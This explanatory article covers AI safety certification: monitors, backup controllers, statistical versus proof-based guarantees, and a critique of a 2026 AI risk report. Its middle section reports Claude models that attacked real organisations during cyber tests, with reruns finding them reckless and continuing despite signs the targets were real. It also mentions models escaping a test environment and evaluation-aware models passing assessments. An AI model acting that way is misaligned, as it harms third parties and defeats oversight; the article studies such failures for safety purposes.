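A *run-time monitor* compares the model's predictions with what happens while the system is operating. If the cart is four metres from the centre line and gusts are at most five metres, its next position must be between −3 and 7. If the sensor then shows 9, the model is wrong, and the monitor can hand control to a simpler *backup controller*, which might stop the cart. Ammann suggests the same precaution for Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. Its developers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs in their simulation. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error had no certified limit.

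Monitoring is useful when a guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong. In the total-risk calculation, a monitor that catches nine in ten model errors in time reduces the chance of harm from a wrong model from 10% to 1%, and the total risk from about 0.1% to 0.01%. For a developer who already has a 10⁻⁶ bound, adding the monitor reduces the total risk far more than a proof would. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but adds that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee." This isn't true of a conditional guarantee, but he has a point about the word "guarantee", because buyers may not realise that it is conditional.

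Monitors work best for errors that become visible before they do harm. An eight-metre gust near the centre line alerts the cart's monitor in time. If the same gust pushes the cart outward from ten metres, the cart ends up at 13, and the monitor detects the error only as the cart fails. A monitor also can't detect changes in something that nobody measures, such as a crack in an axle. Wrong probabilities take time to detect. If strong gusts occur in one second in 1,000, but the model gives them a probability of one in a million, the first one takes about 17 minutes on average to appear.

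False alarms are another problem. If sensor noise triggers the monitor once in 10,000 seconds on average, the cart stops about every three hours. An operator who gets tired of this may raise the threshold, which makes real errors harder to catch.

A backup controller can also make the main controller much easier to verify. In the *black-box simplex* architecture, which Ammann describes, the main controller can be a network that nobody understands. The verifier only has to check that the backup could still recover after the network's next few commands. For the cart, the backup is the rule that steers halfway back to the line, which provably keeps the cart within ten metres of it if gusts are at most five. Before each of the network's commands takes effect, a program calculates where the command would put the cart without wind. The program allows the command if that position is within five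 metres of the line, because the cart will then still be within ten after the worst gust. Otherwise the backup steers for that second. The cart therefore stays within ten metres of the line, whatever the network commands. In Ammann's version, the check looks at least two steps ahead, so that the backup can take over in time.

Checking each command and keeping a proven backup protect people from a bad controller but not from a bad model. The program that approves the commands and the proof about the backup both assume that gusts stay below five metres per second, so a gust of eight metres per second can make both fail. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend that the backup rely on weaker assumptions than the main system. For example, a parking brake can hold the cart in much stronger winds than its steering can handle.

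Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a file to strangers or releasing a virus. In such cases the check has to come before the action, and it relies on a model that may be wrong about the consequences.

### Specifications that miss the harm

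A cart that stays within ten metres of the centre line may still run over someone's foot. If the specification doesn't rule this out, it can happen even though the proof is correct, and the world model may be perfect. A monitor that checks for deviations from the model's predictions won't catch this, because the cart is behaving as predicted. Harm adds equally to the total risk whether the model or the specification is at fault, so the developer has to include both in the chance that the argument fails.

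Like the scoring program for the cart's routes, a simple measure of harm can fail once a system optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. One such specification is "stay within ten metres", unlike "stay as close to the line as possible".

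Ammann would not try to specify human values, only the states that a system must not enter. Sometimes it also helps to write the specification for the whole system rather than for one component. Nobody can define a pedestrian for a camera, but an engineer can require that a car never hits anything above a certain size. This works less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how. Ammann suggests that AI systems could look for surprising cases in which a specification permits something bad, though such a search can't show that no mistakes remain.

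### Test machines connected to the internet

In 2026, a false assumption about an AI system's surroundings led to real break-ins. Anthropic had tested Claude models on hacking exercises in which the model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that had built the exercises, and neither company knew the machines were online.

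The models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. These cases are separate from the attack during a British government test described in the previous section.

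Nobody had issued a formal certificate for these exercises. A verifier using a world model with no outside connection could have proved that no action by Claude would harm a third party. The proof would have been correct for that model but useless in practice, because the real network had an outside connection. A PAC guarantee from simulations of the same isolated network would have failed for the same reason, however many runs it used.

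The assumption of isolation can also start out true and become false because of what the AI system does. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude did not need such a flaw because the connection was already open. Checking the network before the test would have revealed the open connection, but probably not the unknown flaw.

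Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their prompts. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that reading and found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the original incident, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

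The assumption about the network was wrong, and the developers would also have been wrong to count on the models to stop once they detected signs that the targets were real. A second such safeguard reduces the total risk only if it works when the first has failed.

The investigation also tested which monitors would have caught the attacks. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught them. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a system's description of its environment can repeat the system's mistake. An alarm that went off whenever a test machine contacted an outside address would not have depended on Claude's judgment of whether the environment was real.

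## What each kind of certificate entitles one to believe

People can conclude too much or too little from a certificate, even if the world model is accurate and the specification covers every harm. The developer who ran the tests and a regulator who only reads the results may also have good reason to draw different conclusions.

### Confidence and credence

After 3,000 trips without a failure, the cart's developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of trips. This means that a cart that fails on 0.1% of trips or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The test alone doesn't justify a 95% degree of belief, or *credence*, that this particular cart is that safe. The right credence also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the cart was that safe.

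Suppose the cart either never fails or is unsafe and fails on one trip in 1,000. A safe cart always passes, and an unsafe one has about a 5% chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, a clean record divides the odds that the cart is unsafe by about 20, whatever they were before.

| Credence that the cart is unsafe, before the test | After 3,000 clean trips | Resulting chance of a failure in the next 1,000 trips |
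|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5% | 3% |
| 90% | 31% | 20% |
| 99% | 83% | 53% |

Expressed as counts, the third row means that if 900 of every 1,000 submitted carts are unsafe, about 45 of those will pass along with the 100 safe ones, so 31% of the certified carts are unsafe. The same certificate is weaker evidence of safety when a larger share of the submitted carts are unsafe.

More testing soon outweighs the starting opinion. After 6,000 clean trips, the person who began at 90% should be down to 2%. But this works only for failures that the test could plausibly have revealed. Someone who worries that the cart fails once in a million trips should hardly change their mind after 3,000 clean trips, because such a cart would pass that test 99.7% of the time.

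An unsafe cart can't have a valid proof of safety. Anyone who trusts the checker should therefore respond to a proof by lowering their credence that the cart is unsafe in the model to zero, whatever it was before. In practice, the checker could have a bug or the theorem could be misstated. If an unsafe cart had a one-in-a-million chance of passing for such a reason, even someone who was 99% sure that it was unsafe should drop to about 0.01%.

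This kind of calculation usually isn't possible for an estimate that is correct only in the limit, because nobody knows how often an unsafe system would also get a low estimate.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Some computer scientists and philosophers have doubted that proofs about programs deserve this much trust. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They said nobody does this with proofs that programs meet their specifications, because those proofs are long and dull. Omohundro thinks the article set computer science back by decades, and blames the attitude behind it for today's buggy and insecure infrastructure.

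The objection is now much weaker for the proof itself, because a small trusted kernel can check a proof that nobody reads, but it still applies to the statement. Only people who read and use the 5,600 lines of definitions behind a theorem are likely to notice a subtle error in them. Similarly, anyone who tried to build on the programs verified without postconditions would soon have noticed that the proofs didn't cover the programs' results.

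Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification*. A program as a mathematical object can be proved correct, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no proof can rule out that a chip overheats. What people know about physical machines comes from experience. Fetzer was right, but the objection also applies to sampling in a simulator, which tests a model rather than a machine. A proof about the cart therefore entitles one to believe that the cart stays inside the region if the cart and the wind behave as modelled. The total-risk calculation in the previous section adds the chance that they don't.

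### Probabilistic proofs in mathematics

Philosophers of mathematics have debated since the 1990s whether random sampling can replace a proof. Their main example is the *Miller–Rabin test*, which checks whether a large number n is prime. A computer picks a random number b below n and does a quick calculation with the two. If the result proves that n is composite (not prime), b is called a *witness*. Primes have no witnesses, but Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that if n is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. The chance that 15 random picks include no witness for a composite n is therefore at most 1/4¹⁵, which is less than one in a billion.

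Mathematicians don't accept such a result as a proof that n is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason for refusing, that is, no good reason to do with finding out what is true. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he looked for a goal that would explain their choice.

Neither certainty nor completeness explains why mathematicians accept a proof. They accept the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, although it takes up about 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians and almost certainly contains mistakes. Published proofs also routinely skip steps. Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and decades passed before anyone published a full one.

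Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, proposed a property that does separate the two. A proof is *transferable* if an expert can become convinced by considering its steps, without having to trust the author. Long proofs and proofs with gaps can be transferable, but a published list of 100 non-witnesses is not, because a large composite number has plenty of non-witnesses and the author could have searched for them. The list convinces only readers who believe that the author picked the numbers at random. Easwaran calls transferability a social virtue, since a mathematician who worked alone would have no use for it. Fallis responded in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledging that his earlier work had considered only the goals of individuals.

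Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that readers don't need the author's list of random numbers. They can choose their own and repeat the test until convinced. He pointed out that ordinary proofs also leave work to the reader. A paper may state without proof that 3/10 is less than 4/13, and readers can check this in several ways. Easwaran had anticipated the suggestion. He thinks a reader who repeats the test gets new evidence instead of the author's argument, much as when scientists repeat an experiment. He grants that reproducible results serve the sciences well and leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on more.

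In practice, how far outsiders can trust a safety certificate depends on whether they can repeat the test. An auditor who has the cart's simulator can run another 3,000 trips with fresh random numbers in moments, and then doesn't need to trust the developer's sample. But an auditor usually can't repeat three million miles of road tests, or test a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. In those cases the auditor has to take the developer's word that the tests took place as described.

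### Random beacons and redrawing

Easwaran considers whether a fixed public list of random-looking numbers, such as the digits of π, could remove the need to trust a proof's author. The author couldn't tailor the list to the number n being tested, but could still pick n after seeing the list. If an argument needs only some prime from a large set, the author could search the set for a composite number that happens to pass. Similarly, a developer could tune a controller to a fixed list of test cases.

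In Dalrymple's plan for sampled certificates at ARIA, an auditor checks the random numbers against a verifiable random beacon, a public source that publishes new numbers at regular times, so there is no fixed list to tune a system to. The developer has to commit to the system first, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of the controller, the simulator and the test plan, and naming a future beacon value. That value then determines every gust in all 3,000 trips, so the developer can't have picked gusts that suit the controller or tuned the controller to handle them. The auditor can also recompute any trip.

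However, a beacon doesn't stop the developer from trying again. Suppose the cart fails on exactly 0.1% of trips, so it just misses the standard. It has a 5% chance of passing each test of 3,000 trips. Running 20 tests and submitting only the best one gives a 64% chance of a pass, the same as with 20 different unsafe controllers. If the beacon publishes a number every minute, running a test with each number from a single hour raises the chance to 95%. The certificate would still match the beacon, and every trip in it would be genuine.

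Redrawing mainly helps systems whose failure rates are close to the limit. A cart that fails on 0.2% of trips has only a 5% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests. A cart that fails on 1% would almost certainly fail a million tests in a row. A regulator can therefore reduce the problem by setting the limit well below the failure rate that would be unacceptable.

The auditor can also divide the permitted error among the attempts, but only if they know how many there were. A sampled certificate should therefore come with a complete list of attempts. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for similar reasons. The list has to cover all versions of the design, because a developer could otherwise change one weight in the controller and register it as a new system. Proofs don't need such a list, because failed attempts don't make a valid proof any less valid.

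Outsiders also need to know which system a certificate is about. Ammann's 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme no longer mentions beacons, but it emphasises this problem. A regulator can act on a vendor's proof only if it has good reason to think the proof is about the system in question. Sometimes the vendor must also provide this assurance without revealing sensitive information.

Cryptography can help if the system is an AI model running on the developer's own computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. If a beacon chose the prompts, an auditor could confirm that the committed model had produced every answer in a sampled test. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026)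 puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, 3,000 runs of the simulated population with a language model, which would take more than two weeks without proofs, would take three to four years on the same computer. The proof would not show whether the prompts resembled those in real use.

### Why primality testing is a special case

Cryptographic software routinely uses the Miller–Rabin test to generate encryption keys. The test has two advantages that sampled safety tests generally lack, so its use in cryptography doesn't by itself justify placing similar trust in them.

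Its error bound holds for every number n. The only randomness is in the computer's choice of b, so even an adversary who picks the worst n cannot push the error above the bound without predicting b. In a sampled safety test, the bound depends on the cases being chosen at random, so it fails if an adversary picks them.

A simpler primality test is closer to safety testing in this respect. It checks whether bⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, which is true for every b from 1 to n − 1 if n is prime. Most composite numbers fail for most values of b. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is a Carmichael number, meaning a composite number that passes for every b that shares no factor with it. Carmichael numbers with only large prime factors pass for nearly every b. Carmichael numbers are so rare that the test is very reliable for a random n, but anyone who wants to fool it can choose one.

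The second advantage is a gap between the possibilities. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* compares the test to drawing balls from an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. If the first 15 balls are white, the second possibility is practically ruled out. A safety tester draws from an urn that may contain any share of black balls. After 15 white ones, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18% are black. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes three billion draws, all of them white.

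Rabin's theorem guarantees the gap, so most of the justification comes from a deductive proof completed before the sampling starts. If engineers could prove that every unsafe controller of a certain type fails on at least a quarter of all test cases, a few dozen random tests would be enough to certify a controller of that type too. No such theorem can hold for neural networks in general, since an attacker can plant flaws that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

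### Knowing and being nearly sure

Hamami argues that even the Miller–Rabin test doesn't let anyone *know* that a number is prime. Most philosophers who study knowledge deny that people can know, before they hear the result, that their lottery ticket has lost, even if its chance of winning is one in a million. If they knew, they would have no reason to keep the ticket. If 15 picks without a witness were enough to know that n is prime, one could deduce, and so know, that the next random pick won't be a witness either. But one would then know the outcome of a random draw from probabilities alone, which is what these philosophers deny in the lottery case. Hamami concludes that the test lets one know only that n is very probably prime.

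One reply is that the test's result depends on whether n is prime. The result would almost certainly have been different if n were composite, whereas the odds printed on a lottery ticket are the same for winners and losers. Hamami agrees that this puts the tester in a better position than the ticket holder, but does not accept that it is enough for knowledge. In the rare case where n is composite and all the picks miss this, the tester would see no sign of the error.

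Hamami allows that someone may know that all ravens are black after seeing only some of them. In his view, this case differs from the Miller–Rabin test because the observer has no prior reason to expect exceptions, whereas a user of the test knows in advance that some composite numbers will pass. Safety testers are in the same position as the Miller–Rabin user, because they choose their test's error rate.

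Hamami also draws on the philosopher Martin Smith's idea that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's falsehood would need explaining. Suppose a cart passes the 3,000-trip test but turns out to fail on one trip in 800. Nobody need have made a mistake, since about one such cart in 40 passes by luck. But if a cart does something that a proof had excluded, there must be a specific cause, such as a bug in the checker, a broken part or a gust stronger than the model allowed. Investigators can look for that cause, and a court may be able to hold someone responsible.

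The table applies the distinction between knowledge and credence to the four basic kinds of guarantee, assuming that the world model is right.

| Guarantee | What one can know | What one can only consider likely | What outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no proof | The system never violates the specification | – | The checker, and that the theorem means what it seems to mean |
| Sound bound | The failure probability is at most the bound | That the next run will go well | The same |
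| PAC guarantee | A system above the limit would probably have failed the test | That this system is below the limit | The same for the test's mathematics, and that the samples were random and the list of attempts is complete |
| Estimate correct in the limit | A long enough run would come close to the right answer | That the present estimate is close | The same for the convergence theorem, and that the program has found every important mode |

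This doesn't mean that a regulator should always prefer knowledge. Hamami limits his argument to knowledge and allows that it may be rational to believe a number is prime based on the test alone. A proof whose premises have a one-in-1,000 chance of being false is more likely to mislead than 15 rounds of Miller–Rabin. To decide whether a system's benefits justify its risks, a regulator needs to know how likely harm is, and a well-founded credence gives that probability directly.

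### Combining proofs and samples

Developers rarely rely on a single certificate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It gives evidence for each step, and the kind of evidence can vary between steps.

For example, a developer can combine the proof that the cart withstands gusts of up to five metres with the five weeks of wind measurements, about three million seconds, that contain no stronger gust. The developer can then conclude, again with 95% confidence, that the cart has at most a 0.1% chance of leaving the region on a 1,000-second trip. The proof can't make this conclusion more certain than the measurements are.

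The first cart needs as much data with the proof as without it. Testing 3,000 whole trips of 1,000 seconds also takes three million seconds, and it gives the same bound with the same confidence. But the developer would have to repeat those trips for every new controller, while the wind measurements cover every controller that has a proof. If strong gusts are more common than the developer claims, the chance of five weeks without one was at most 5%, and repeated attempts don't increase that chance, even if the developer designs 20 more controllers. It therefore makes sense to sample the parts of the world that stay the same and prove the claims about the parts that developers keep changing.

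If a safety case relies on several samples, the chances of error add up. With separate 95% certificates for the wind, tyres, brakes and sensors, the developer can claim only 80% confidence that all four hold. Raising each certificate to 98.75% restores the overall confidence to 95%, but takes about 46% more clean tests.

Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can strengthen each other if they are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers don't want, and the model then passes two assessments. An aligned model would always pass, while a misaligned one would pass each with probability 20%. If the results are independent, a misaligned model has a 4% chance of passing both, and the probability that this model is misaligned falls to about 4%. But if a misaligned model that recognises one assessment as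 a test always recognises the other too, its chance of passing both may still be 20%, in which case the probability of misalignment falls only to 17%.

### A risk report without certificates

Developers of the most capable AI models currently use neither proofs nor statistical certificates to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk in 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the part about misalignment as more formalised than the other two. That part makes eight main claims, many of which express likelihood in words. For example, the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that Anthropic does not know about and that affects their behaviour everywhere.

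Anthropic bases the second of these claims on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the reasons are. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which could weaken both the assessment of the current models and the evidence from earlier ones.

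METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

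This last criticism is the most serious. If Anthropic's methods would have led to the same verdict for a dangerous model, the verdict is no reason to think that the model is safe. Unlike the risk report's verbal grades, a statistical certificate puts a limit on the chance of such a mistake. For the cart, the limit was 5%.

The review also has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other people can't check this conclusion, so in Easwaran's terms the argument isn't transferable.

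METR had far more access when it reviewed another part of the report, on AI systems that automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The extra access gave METR better grounds for its judgement, but readers had to take more of the evidence on trust.

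Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. She also worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature, because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Random beacons and cryptographic proofs become useful only once a developer has committed to such a claim, for example "fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs", and defined what counts as a run and as a failure.
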